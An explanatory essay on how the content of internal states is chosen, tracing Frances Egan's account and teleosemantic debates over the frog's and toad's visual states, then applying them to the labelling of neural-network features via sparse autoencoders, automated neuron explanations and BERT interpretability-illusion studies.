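# Choosing what an internal state represents: explanatory context and the trade-off between simple, general and disjunctive contents

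## Internal states, their contents and the labels given to them

Neuroscientists, philosophers of mind and AI researchers often explain what a system does by saying what its parts represent. They might say that a nerve cell in the visual cortex represents an edge, or that a unit inside an image classifier represents a dog's ear. The evidence for such a claim is usually a correlation, which rarely singles out one thing. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex, for example, respond when a bright patch lies next to a dark patch at a certain angle, and neuroscientists traditionally describe them as edge detectors. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, observe that such a cell could just as well be representing an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a scrap of surface texture. Calling it an edge detector therefore means choosing one of these. Philosophers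 have argued since the 1980s about what could justify the choice, and people who study artificial neural networks now face it whenever they label a neuron.

### The adder and its two mappings

An internal state is a physical or computational condition inside a system, such as a neuron's firing, that helps produce behaviour. Its content is what it represents, which determines when the state is accurate and when it is in error. Philosophers call a state that carries content a vehicle. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the land is the content.

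The philosopher Frances Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2020), explains the distinction with a machine that adds. Suppose that the machine works with voltages. Voltages never repeat exactly, so the theorist first has to group them: everything between 1.9 and 2.1 volts, say, counts as one type of state. Egan calls this grouping the realization function, $f_R$, and it yields the vehicles. An interpretation function, $f_I$, then assigns a number to each type. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the physical states at the two inputs and $p_3$ for the state that they cause at the output. The machine adds if, for every pair of inputs,

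$$f_I(f_R(p_3)) = f_I(f_R(p_1)) + f_I(f_R(p_2)).$$

When the inputs are in the states that stand for 2 and 3, they cause the output to enter the state that stands for 5. The causes and effects are all voltages. The numbers are introduced only by $f_I$, and they compactly describe which states cause which.

The physical states need not be voltages. In Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a 2026 summary of a book on the subject, they are populations of firing neurons. Neurons and laptops are both noisy, and Egan's *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* grants that the description idealises but holds that it can still be approximately true of how the system's states cause one another. Egan calls the numbers mathematical content. Most of the disputes concern cognitive content, which comes from the domain of the capacity under study, such as edges in a theory of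 vision or the position of the hand in a theory of reaching.

The causal clause in the definition matters because mappings are easy to find, as Egan points out in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock in the morning sun, whose temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 stand for 0, and T+1 and T+3 stand for 1, the rock has gone through the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, as a NOT gate (a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) does when its output feeds back into its input. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, if such a mapping is enough for computation, any sufficiently complex physical system performs every computation in a broad class. The usual remedy is to require that each state cause the next. The rock doesn't meet this requirement, because the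 sun causes the warming, and in the evening the same rock at temperature T might well cool instead.

For neural networks there is a stricter causal test. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, hold that a network implements an algorithm only if interventions on the two match. Changing an internal state of the network and letting it run on must give the same result as the corresponding change in the algorithm. This test is not enough by itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network maps onto any algorithm. They also tested language models on completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to". Even models with random weights matched the chosen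 algorithm on 100 per cent of interventions once the researchers had fitted a flexible enough mapping. Allowing only linear mappings removes the problem, but that restriction is an assumption about how networks encode information, and it needs its own defence.

Simple devices also leave a choice of labels. Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation* (2026), discusses a gate whose output voltage is high whenever at least one input is high. The gate computes OR if high voltage stands for "true", and AND if low voltage does, since its output is low only when both inputs are low. Neither Shagrir nor Egan denies that both readings fit the gate. Shagrir argues that what the voltages represent in the outside world settles which function it computes. Egan answers, in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*, that plain causal facts settle it: which voltages reach the gate, and how the robot arm connected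 to it then moves.

### Why error needs a determinate content

If a state represented everything that it correlates with, we would lose the notion of a mistake. Suppose that the adder, given 2 and 3, goes into the state that stands for 6. That answer is wrong relative to the interpretation function. Without the interpretation, there are only three voltages, one of which follows from the other two by ordinary physics, and none of them is wrong. Egan treats determinate content and the possibility of error as two requirements that are either both met or both unmet. A state can be inaccurate only if something fixes the condition under which it is accurate.

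Correlation alone cannot explain how an internal state misrepresents something. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first the wearer reaches left for things that are on the right. It is natural to say that the visual system misrepresents where things are, yet the wearer's internal states carry as much information about location as anyone else's, because the flip is perfectly regular. Their second example is a brain region that responds to faces and, hypothetically, just as strongly to electrical outlets that look like faces. Judged by information alone, the region represents "face or outlet" and is accurate every time. Its response to an outlet counts as an error if we instead assign it the content "face", on the ground that its task is to pick out other people.

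The causal process is the same under either description, but, as Egan puts it in the book summary, it now divides into accurate runs and mistakes.

### One state, several candidates

In Egan's example of a mistake, a state that responds to cats also responds now and then to a large rat on a dark night. Adding a photograph of a cat gives three cases, which are enough to show how the candidate contents differ in what they apply to.

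| Candidate content | A cat on the wall | A photograph of a cat | A large rat in the dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | accurate | error | error |
| cat-like pattern on the retina | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| small furry animal | accurate | error | accurate |
| cat, or large rat in the dark | accurate | error | accurate |

"Cat" is a distal content, about something in the world, while "cat-like pattern on the retina" is a proximal content, about the input itself. A chain of causes runs from the animal to the state, and every link correlates with the state. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, trace the chain from a dog through the reflected light and the projection on the retina to the neural activation, and find nothing in the causal story that favours one link over the others. The proximal reading also has the odd consequence that responding to the rat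 was not a mistake, because the pattern really was on the retina.

Candidate contents also differ in breadth. "Small furry animal" is more general than "cat", and it makes the state's response to the rat correct rather than mistaken. So does "cat, or large rat in the dark". That content is disjunctive, meaning that it has no single term in the vocabulary in use and can be stated only as a list joined by "or". The two contents agree on all three occasions in the table but differ over rabbits. If the state represents small furry animals, rabbits in plain view ought to set it off. If they never do, the disjunctive content fits the evidence better. Jerry Fodor, who made cases like the rat famous, called the difficulty of excluding such contents the disjunction problem.

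Philosophers have debated these differences mostly through the example of the frog, which snaps its tongue at any small dark thing that moves across its view. Egan's list of what the frog's internal state might represent includes fly, food, fly or BB (an airgun pellet), small dark moving thing, and even "undetached fly part". In a pond where nearly all the small dark moving things are flies, and flies are food, an observer cannot tell most of these contents apart by watching the frog.

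### Neural networks, features and labels

The same question arises for artificial neural networks, where researchers can record and alter every internal state. A network is a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. The numbers are called activations, and each position in the list is called a neuron. A layer with $d$ neurons therefore turns every input into a point in a $d$-dimensional space, called the activation space.

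A direction in that space assigns a fixed weight to each neuron. In a layer of two neurons, an input that produces the activations (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), while one that produces (4, −3) scores zero. A single neuron is the direction that gives every other neuron a weight of zero. Researchers look at directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, which *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes as a language model encoding more features than its activation space has dimensions, so that features have to share neurons.

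The sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling such a mixture apart. It is a second, small network, which researchers train on activations recorded from the first. What goes in is an activation vector $x$ with $d$ numbers, taken from one place in the model while it processes a token (a word or piece of a word). *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) sets out the usual form:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,z.$$

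The encoder, on the left, turns $x$ into a code $z$ of $m$ numbers, none of them negative, where $m$ is often much larger than $d$. The decoder, on the right, tries to rebuild $x$ from the code. The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what training adjusts, and it adjusts them to make this sum small:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original, which keeps the code tied to the model's activations. The second adds up the numbers in the code, which pushes most of them to zero, so that only a few units are active at a time. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Each of the $m$ units has a number $z_i$, which measures how strongly it is active on a given token, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which gives its direction in the model's activation space.

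Neither term refers to cats, coffee or anything else that a unit might represent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, cautions that a low training loss does not by itself imply interpretability. Someone still has to examine what activates a unit and say what the unit represents. The designer's choices also affect which units there are to interpret, since a larger $m$ can split one unit into several narrower ones.

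The usual word for these units is "feature", which has caused much confusion. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), the philosopher Iwan Williams argues that the word conflates vehicle and content, and he quotes two influential papers to show it. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "early layers contain features like edge or curve detectors", where features are parts of the network. Nelson Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 of a neuron that fires only for "a specific visual feature, such as the color red", where the feature is a property of the image. Each paper also uses the word in the other sense elsewhere.

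Later definitions mostly place features inside the network but differ on what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, sparse-autoencoder units and components of circuits as things that researchers call features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence of some concept and is causally relevant to it. This definition ties every feature to a concept, which is awkward if the question is which concept that should be.

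From here on, "feature" means an internal state of a network, whether a neuron, a direction or a sparse-autoencoder unit, and "property" means what a feature responds to in the input. A feature's label is the short description that a researcher or a program attaches to it. The label is a proposal about the feature's content, and it can be wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives an example in its title. The feature may represent coffee, in which case its activations on coffins are errors. It may instead represent the run of letters that the two words share, which is a proximal content, and then it makes no errors. Its content could also be "coffee or coffin", which fits the same activations. The paper warns that being able to give a feature a descriptive label does not show that the label captures what the feature does in the network's computation.

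In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask what makes a network's state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things, a question philosophers have long asked about brains. Philosophers have appealed to the state's causes, the function evolution gave it, and structural resemblance between states and the world. Egan argues that each of these leaves several candidate contents, and that the purposes of whoever is giving the explanation must help decide among them. If that is right, a label such as "edge" or "coffee" depends partly on the theorist, and it is reasonable to ask how much.

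## How the capacity being explained narrows the choice

The frog became a standard case after Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts published *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* in 1959. Philosophers still disagree about whether the state that triggers its tongue strike represents a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing. Many have looked to biology for the answer, but the biological arguments don't fully settle the question. Egan thinks the answer depends on what one is trying to explain about the frog.

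### What the frog's state is for

Teleosemantics bases content on biological function. Hearts pump blood and make whooshing sounds, but only the pumping is their function. On the usual account, which Neander (1991) defended, a trait's function is the effect that led natural selection to favour it. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping. Likewise, a state can have the function of indicating flies but fail to perform it, as when an airgun pellet sets it off. Teleosemanticists count such failures as misrepresentation.

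Philosophers disagree about which function the frog's state has. Egan's *Content is pragmatic* (2020) attributes the content "fly" to Kim Sterelny, "frog food" to Ruth Millikan and "small dark moving thing" to Karen Neander. The argument for "fly" is that frogs that snapped at flies ate well and left offspring, so natural selection seems to have favoured the mechanism because it fired when a fly was near.

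Millikan's argument that the frog's visual signal represents frog food depends on which part of the frog uses the signal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out the argument, the visual system produces the signal and the motor system that throws the tongue consumes it. The motor system's function is to get food into the frog, because doing so helped earlier frogs survive. Millikan then asks what had to be present on the occasions when the motor system responded to the signal and succeeded in its normal way. There had to be food in front of the frog, but it didn't matter whether the food was a fly or some other insect. The argument also excludes proximal contents, because neither a retinal image nor the light reflected from a fly can feed a frog.

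Neander objected that this method includes too many conditions in the content. An infected fly or a nearby crow would also have spoiled the benefit of the meal, so by this method the state should represent uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan replied that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries that information, so the visual system cannot have the function of signalling it. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the content depend partly on what the eye can pick up, and that kind of consideration favours Neander's own answer.

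Paul Pietroski argues against Millikan's theory using an imaginary species, the kimu. A mutation makes red things cause an enjoyable brain state in some of these colour-blind creatures. The mutants climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Natural selection favours the mutation for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state represents a place free of snorf, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the mutants would eagerly walk over to it. Millikan accepts this consequence of her theory. She says that a tortoise can think that there is food this way, although no animal can see that a thing is nutritious.

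Neander's answer stays closer to what the animal can detect. According to Collier's *Seeing Past Causes*, the principle of Neander's 2017 book, *A Mark of the Mental*, is that a simple state represents F if and only if its function is to have F as its cause. Neander's main case is the toad, which catches prey much as the frog does. Egan's *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science* (2022) summarises the physiology. When the T5-2 cells in the toad's midbrain become active, the toad turns towards its target with no further processing in between, so these cells are the best candidate for the vehicle. They respond to things of constant width and varying length that move in the direction of their long axis, as a worm does. They respond to a worm-like shape even if the toad could not eat it, but not to food that looks different. Neander concludes that the cells represent a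 moving worm-like stimulus at a certain place.

She and Peter Schulte also appeal to how vision scientists explain perception in general. On the standard view, a visual system represents an object's surface features before it represents the deeper properties that matter for survival. If the frog's state represented food and no earlier state represented surface features, the frog would be an exception.

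These arguments all cite something true about how the mechanism came to exist, so its history does not settle which of them is right. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga distinguishes two kinds of indeterminacy. "Horizontal" indeterminacy concerns the links in the causal chain, such as the insect and the pattern of light on the retina. "Vertical" indeterminacy concerns the properties of a single link, such as an insect that is small, nutritious and free of poison. Artiga thinks that Millikan's question about the consumer resolves the horizontal kind, because catching a pattern of light does an animal no good. It does not separate the properties of the insect, since each of them helps to explain why catching it was worthwhile. Artiga proposes a revised teleological theory that is meant to resolve the vertical kind as well.

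The same difficulty arises with much simpler organisms. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their home waters leads down to the oxygen-free sediment where they thrive. Fred Dretske considered a case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which somebody holds a bar magnet near the bacteria and draws them up to their deaths. The magnets' function could plausibly be to indicate oxygen-free sediment, in which case they have misrepresented where it lies, or to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they have done so perfectly.

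One natural approach is to prefer whichever function gives the best explanation, and Nicholas Shea does something like this in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). The fact that the frog's cells fire at little black things explains its success only when combined with the fact that little black things in a pond tend to be nutritious. An explanation that starts from the cells' correlation with nutritious flying objects doesn't need this addition, and Shea takes this more direct correlation to fix the content.

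Egan replies that the directness comes from how the theorist poses the question. The frog benefits from its cells' correlation with small dark moving things just as much as from their correlation with food. Mentioning food makes the explanation shorter only because the theorist has already described the task as getting nutrients. Shea regards explanatory relations as objective, and Egan does not dispute that the correlations are objective. But teleosemantics was supposed to fix content without relying on anyone's preferences, and she objects that there are too many correlations and that a preference for short, transparent explanations is a fact about theorists.

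### The visual filter and the reaching arm

Egan's own account starts from what computational scientists do when they explain a capacity. Her longest-serving example, which she was already using in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* (1992), is the theory of vision that David Marr published in 1982. Marr proposed that an early stage of vision filters the image on the retina. The input is the light intensity $I(x, y)$ at each point, and the output is

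$$\nabla^2 G * I(x,y), \quad \text{where} \quad \nabla^2 G(r) = -\frac{1}{\pi\sigma^4}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

$G$ is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve that blurs the image, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the blur. The Laplacian, $\nabla^2$, adds the second derivatives in the two directions, which measure how the slope of the brightness changes from place to place. The formula on the right combines the blur and the Laplacian into one set of weights, with $r$ as the distance from the point where the filter is centred. The weights are negative within $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ of that point and positive further out, where they fade towards zero. The asterisk stands for convolution, which centres these weights on every point of the image in turn, multiplies each intensity by its weight and adds up the results.

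The weights cancel on an evenly lit patch, giving an output of zero, but they don't cancel near a sharp change in brightness. We can see this, ignoring the blur, in a single row of points with brightness 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20. For each of the four inner points, we add the brightness of its two neighbours and subtract twice its own. The results are 0, 10, −10, 0, so the output switches from positive to negative just where the brightness jumps. Marr and Ellen Hildreth built their model of edge detection on finding such places, called zero-crossings. Marr called the formula "a precise specification of what the retina does" from a computational point of view, though he granted that the retina does much else.

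Egan takes a second example from Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise, who published a theory of reaching in 2005. A person sits at a table and wants to pick something up. In their model the brain solves the problem in three steps:

$$f(\theta) = X_{ee}, \qquad X_t - X_{ee} = X_{dv}, \qquad g(X_{dv}) = \Delta\theta.$$

The brain first computes the hand's location $X_{ee}$, in coordinates centred on the eyes, from the joint angles $\theta$ and other signals from the body. It then subtracts this from the target's location, $X_t$, to get the difference vector $X_{dv}$. Finally, it converts that vector into the changes of joint angle, $\Delta\theta$, needed to reach the target. If the target is 30 centimetres to the right and 40 ahead, and the hand is 10 to the right and 15 ahead, the hand must move 20 to the right and 25 forward. The brain keeps updating the calculation until the difference is zero.

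A sailor could do the same subtraction. If a treasure lies 30 miles east and 40 miles north of the port, and the ship is 10 miles east and 15 miles north of the port, the course to the treasure is 20 miles east and 25 miles north. Egan uses the comparison to separate mathematical from cognitive content. Both cases have the same mathematical contents, two vectors and their difference, but the cognitive contents are the positions of a hand and a cup in one and of a ship and a treasure in the other.

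Egan holds that a computational mechanism has its mathematical content essentially, since a mechanism that computed a different function would be a different mechanism, but that its cognitive content could have been different. She borrows a thought experiment from Martin Davies in which a component of one creature's visual system computes the shape of surfaces from small differences between the two eyes' images. A physically identical component in another creature's auditory system computes properties of sounds. If the two components were swapped, neither creature would behave differently, but the components' states would have new cognitive contents even though nothing inside the components had changed. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of Egan's 2025 book, doubts that states used so differently would be of the same kind.

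### The theory and its gloss

If the same mechanism can have different cognitive contents, the description of the mechanism has to leave those contents out. Egan therefore divides a computational explanation into the theory proper and an accompanying informal interpretation, which she calls a gloss. *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models* (2018) puts five things in the theory proper. Four of them describe the mechanism: the mathematical function, the algorithm that computes it, the structures that the algorithm maintains, and the processes that operate on those structures. These four would be the same even on a planet where light behaved so differently that the filter didn't help with seeing.

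The remaining part of the theory, which Egan calls the ecological component, describes the animal's normal surroundings. For Marr's filter, the crucial fact is that there is usually a physical boundary in the scene when sharp changes in intensity coincide at several widths of blur. Together, the five parts explain how the animal sees what is where. They refer to boundaries, internal structures and the correlation between them, without adding that the structures represent the boundaries.

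That statement belongs to the gloss. Marr's theory contains a structure named EDGE, which Egan writes in capitals to show that she means the vehicle. Marr could have named it for its shape, as he did with BLOB and BAR, or called it "INTERNAL STRUCTURE #17". The name EDGE indicates the structure's role in recovering the layout of the scene. Egan treats the claim that EDGE represents edges as shorthand for the facts in the ecological component.

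The theory could do without the gloss, whose main use is to show that the theory answers the question that prompted it. People want to know how an animal sees the things around it, and a formula for filtering light intensities doesn't look like an answer until someone explains that the filter's output helps to represent edges. In 1992 Egan compared contents to the mechanical models of nineteenth-century physics. James Clerk Maxwell pictured Faraday's lines of force as liquid flowing through tubes, which made an abstract theory easier to grasp without requiring anyone to believe that the tubes existed.

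Contents also help scientists and students follow a long process and see what each stage contributes. As with the adder, they make room for mistakes. Egan adds that content can serve as a placeholder. A vision scientist may talk about a structure that represents edges, or about recovering shape from shading, before anyone can state the function or algorithm involved. There is hardly any theory to gloss at that stage, and the description of content guides the search for one. This is probably the most substantial role Egan gives content, because it affects which mechanisms scientists look for.

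### How a task selects contents

When choosing among possible glosses, Egan gives the greatest weight to the capacity that the theory is meant to explain. An explanation of seeing involves properties that affect the light reaching the eye, such as depth, illumination and surface orientation, while one of reaching involves the positions of objects and the angles of joints. The capacity fixes the domain from which contents come, which eliminates most candidates before anyone compares correlations. Within that domain, readers must also be able to recognise and use the content, which matters most when a structure such as EDGE has several kinds of cause.

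Egan argues that no natural relation could determine what an internal state represents on its own. Causation leaves every link in the causal chain as a candidate. Structural resemblance narrows the choice even less, since a system of internal states that shares its structure with one domain will share it with many others.

Even a relation that picked out one property would not be enough for a state to represent that property, because the system must also use the state in a way that helps with the task. Suppose some cells in a visual system fired reliably at the boundaries of objects, but no later process responded to them. A neuroscientist recording from the cells could use the correlation, but the animal could not, so on Egan's account it would not justify saying that the cells represent boundaries.

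The task also determines what counts as an error. In dim light, the visual system may respond to a shadow as it normally responds to the edge of an object. An Ames room distorts the light so that visitors misjudge the space, and the visual system makes systematic errors there. The filter computes $\nabla^2 G * I$ correctly in both cases. It fails only at the task of showing the animal what is where, and scientists call the result a misrepresentation because their explanation starts from the animal's usual success at that task.

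Egan distinguishes this from a mistake in the computation itself, such as the adder giving 6 as the sum of 2 and 3. If damage puts the adder into a state to which the interpretation assigns no number, it has malfunctioned without making a mistake. One can draw this distinction without knowing anything about how the adder came to exist.

### Back to the frog

Once the explanatory task is specified, the proposed contents of the frog's state no longer conflict. Egan suggests that *fly* is the better content for explaining the frog's role in its ecological niche, and *small dark moving thing* for explaining how its visual mechanisms work. In a reply to a reader below the online summary of her book, she assigns *food* to a third project, explaining what the process contributes to the frog's survival and well-being.

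Egan also connects these contents to different parts of the causal process. Saying that the state represents a fly emphasises what normally produces it, while saying that it represents frog food emphasises what it leads to, a fed frog. She thinks the state causes the snap, and the content, chosen to suit the explanation, draws attention to one part of what surrounds the state. So she thinks that saying the frog snapped because its state represented food gets the explanation backwards.

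The choice of content affects what counts as an error, as it did with the cat and the rat. When a frog in a laboratory snaps at an airgun pellet, its visual state is inaccurate if it represents flies or food, but accurate if it represents small dark moving things. An ecologist and a vision scientist could therefore disagree about whether the state was inaccurate even if they agreed about everything in the frog's brain and tank.

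Egan relies on ordinary language to exclude stranger candidates, such as "undetached fly part". Scientists write their theories in a language that already has a word for flies, and they have no reason to use more exotic categories.

The toad case shows how much freedom this leaves. Egan awards Neander "a decisive victory" over the other teleosemanticists on this case. Neander had written that an information-processing approach to vision is "primarily concerned with explaining visual processing", and Egan agrees. Given that aim, the evidence about T5-2 cells counts heavily against bug and toad food, because neither describes what the cells respond to. Egan disagrees about the role of evolution, arguing that researchers had to find out what activates the cells before they could say what natural selection had favoured the cells for, so they could not have used the function to work out the content.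 The verdict changes with the aim. According to Orlandi, Egan's book treats "nutritious flying object" as the more appropriate content for explaining how the toad's visual system evolved. The theorist's freedom therefore seems to lie mostly in choosing the question, since experiments largely settle the content once the question is how the toad's cells process what it sees.

Some contents could not be justified by any explanatory purpose. Egan requires "a certain fit between the mechanism and the world". In her example, interpreting a system's states as representing the Dow-Jones share index would be justified only if the states tracked the market, and short of a miracle they could do that only through some causal connection with share prices. In 1992 she had remarked that one could perhaps interpret a visual system as calculating the New York Mets' batting averages, and that this would not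 harm the theory that it was a visual system. The requirement of fit gives a reason to reject the baseball interpretation as a gloss, since nothing in an ordinary visual system varies with the Mets' results. Orlandi objects to Egan that not every attribution of content is equally valid, and Egan agrees with that much. But in an ordinary pond the frog's state tracks flies, food and small dark moving things, so all three contents meet this requirement.

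## How purpose and test data shape the labels of network features

Egan would ask what someone wants to explain about the frog before saying what its internal state represents. Researchers who label the features of neural networks rarely start by asking what they want to explain. They may have hundreds of thousands of features to label, so they want one procedure for all of them. They still have to choose which inputs to look at and what the label is for, and different choices can give the same feature quite different labels.

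### From activating inputs to a label

The usual labelling procedure comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) labelled the neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. Until then, people had mostly labelled neurons by hand, reading the passages that made a neuron most active and looking for something they had in common. Bills and colleagues instead used GPT-4, a much stronger model. They ran many passages through GPT-2 and recorded how active the neuron was on each token. GPT-4 then read the passages with the highest activations and wrote a short label. Next, they gave GPT-4 the label and some passages without their activations, and it predicted how active the neuron would be on each token if the label were right. They scored the label by how closely these predictions matched the recorded activations.

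The score is usually a correlation. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, write $a(x,t)$ for the feature's real activation on token $t$ of passage $x$, and $\hat{a}(x,t,E)$ for the activation that the guessing model, or simulator, expects if the label is $E$. The best label is the one that makes the average correlation as high as possible:

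$$\underset{E}{\arg\max}\;\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\operatorname{corr}_t\big(a(x,t),\, \hat{a}(x,t,E)\big)\right].$$

Suppose a feature's activations on the words "We left Paris in May" are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. Given the label "city names", a simulator might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.97 with the real values. Given "capitalised words", it might predict 10, 0, 10, 0 and 10, and the correlation falls to 0.53. Correlation depends only on the pattern of highs and lows, so predicting 10 instead of 8 for "Paris" does not lower it.

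GPT-4 wrote labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. More than 1,000 of the labels, roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. This may be partly because, as OpenAI points out, a neuron can respond to many distinct things, or to one thing that people have no word for. Scores improved when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised its labels after seeing how the neurons responded to them. Bills and colleagues also found that the labels tended to be too broad.

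Researchers have since changed parts of the procedure but kept its outline. Many now label sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons, and the public website Neuronpedia collects the results. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes a version for image networks. A program writes captions for the images that most activate a neuron, generates a new image from each caption, and keeps the caption whose image activates the neuron most.

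### Models that describe activations in words

Searching a large body of text for passages that activate a feature takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues trained language models to label a feature without this search, using only the feature's direction, which they insert into the model's input where a word would normally go. The training examples were features of Llama-3.1-8B with their Neuronpedia labels. On 1,550 features that the trained model had not seen, a judge model rated its labels 76 out of 100 for similarity to Neuronpedia's, while copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 58.5. When a simulator predicted activations from the labels, the correlation with the actual activations averaged 0.45 for the new labels and 0.43 for Neuronpedia's. The new labels therefore predict activations about as well as the ones the model learned from, though neither set does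 so especially well.

A model trained this way also learns to describe only what the original labels describe. Li and colleagues define a feature's label as a description of the types of input that activate it. They trained separate models to predict how changing an activation affects the output, and training on the labels does not teach a model to make those predictions.

Other models, which Karvonen and colleagues call activation oracles, answer any question a researcher asks about an activation. Researchers train them on questions whose answers are already known from the text that produced the activation, such as what instructions the model under study had received. This limits the method, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), because researchers can train activation oracles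 only where they already know something about what an activation encodes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, avoid the need for known answers by using two models. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector $h$ into a text $z$, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from the text alone. Training makes the average error small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2,$$

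where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt. Always guessing the average activation would explain none of the variation in $h$, and a perfect reconstruction would explain all of it. The trained pairs explain 60 to 80 per cent.

This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers first train both models on summaries of ordinary text, which keeps the descriptions readable, but many of the details are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Statements were right more often when they described the general theme or recurred at several neighbouring tokens. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), which proposes a method for analysing features, notes that the rate of false statements does not fall as training goes on, so low reconstruction error does not guarantee that a given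 sentence is true.

These descriptions also serve a different purpose from feature labels. They concern everything the model's activation vector encodes at one token of one text, whereas people expect a label to hold wherever the feature is active. Labels often fail to do so, even when they were accurate for the text used to produce them.

### One neuron on several datasets

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem with BERT, a language model from 2018. They looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in its last layer. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top ones asked what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others meant. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones opened with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle or a planned football stadium. In a collection of novels, they described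 people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Someone who had seen only the Quora results could naturally have concluded that the neuron represents song titles, or perhaps questions of that form.

To find out how common this was, the researchers picked 25 neurons and 33 directions at random in BERT's activation space. Using about 625,000 sentences from four datasets, they showed annotators the ten sentences in a given dataset that most activated each neuron or direction, along with 29 sets of ten randomly drawn sentences for comparison. The annotators knew which dataset they were reading but not how the sentences had been chosen. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of the random sets. The annotators were therefore not just imagining the patterns for neurons,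 but these patterns changed with the dataset, and each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four.

The result for random directions is the most informative, because nobody had reason to think those directions meant anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute it to the way BERT places similar sentences close together in its 768-dimensional activation space. The sentences that most activate a neuron are the points furthest out in one direction, and these are often neighbours. They may all concern songs because they belong to the same cluster, even if moving in that direction does not generally lead to more sentences about songs. Another dataset occupies another part of the space, with a different cluster at its edge. The researchers confirmed that a simple classifier could use the positions of sentences to identify which of the four datasets they came from.

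They also found that some directions have a stable meaning. They sorted each dataset's sentences into fifths by how strongly they activated a neuron, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. This happened in a single dataset for 23 to 30 per cent of the pairs of neuron and word, and in all four datasets for 1.9 per cent, far more often than chance would produce. So a neuron can track something across all four datasets, something within one of them, or nothing in particular, and in each case the ten sentences that activate it most may look like equally convincing evidence of a meaning.

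Mixing datasets offers some protection against the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) draws its activating passages from the Pile, a large and varied text collection, and each neuron's top passages come from at least two parts of it. The paper also studies neurons that promote one particular next word, which ought to behave more consistently than most. It notes that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

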